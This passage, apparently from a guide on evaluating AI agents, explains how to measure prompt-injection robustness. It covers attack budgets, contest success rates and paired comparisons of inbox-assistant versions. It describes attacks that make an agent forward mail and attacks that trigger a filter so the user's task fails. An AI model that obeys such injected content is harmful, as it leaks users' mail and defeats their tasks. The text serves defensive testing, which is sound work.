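The attack budget includes the attacker's skill, time and knowledge of the defence, as well as the number of attempts. The variety of attackers also matters. Jain and colleagues combined the results of three attacking models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best single model found. But the combined search used three times as many contests, and a single attacker given that many might have found just as many attacks.

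*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest in which expert attackers made 1.8 million attempts on agents that used 22 models. About 60,000 attempts succeeded (roughly 3%). The organizers then used the data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time against all the agents tested. A developer could quote either rate from the same contest, although the lower one is an average over every attempt and the higher one applies to a benchmark built from the results.

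To compare the versions of the inbox assistant fairly, the developer can run a separate search for attacks against each one, with the same attackers, number of attempts, time and feedback. Human attackers learn as they go, so half should start with the old version and half with the new one. If the searches cover the same tasks, the developer can record for each task whether anyone succeeded within the budget and compare the versions with a paired test. Results after 1, 5 and 15 attempts are more informative than a single total. In the Jain study, successes were still rising when the contests ended, so the 15-round rates are not upper limits.

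Filters and limits on actions, such as Progent's, should also be tested this way, against an attacker who can adapt to what they block. If a filter blocks a whole tool result whenever it detects something suspicious, an attacker can stop the user from getting a summary just by triggering the filter. So besides searching for attacks that get mail forwarded, the developer should search for attacks that make the user's task fail.

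Once the developer uses the successful attacks to improve the assistant, those attacks belong to the development set. They are still worth replaying to catch old weaknesses that return, but the next version needs a new search for attacks with the same budget.
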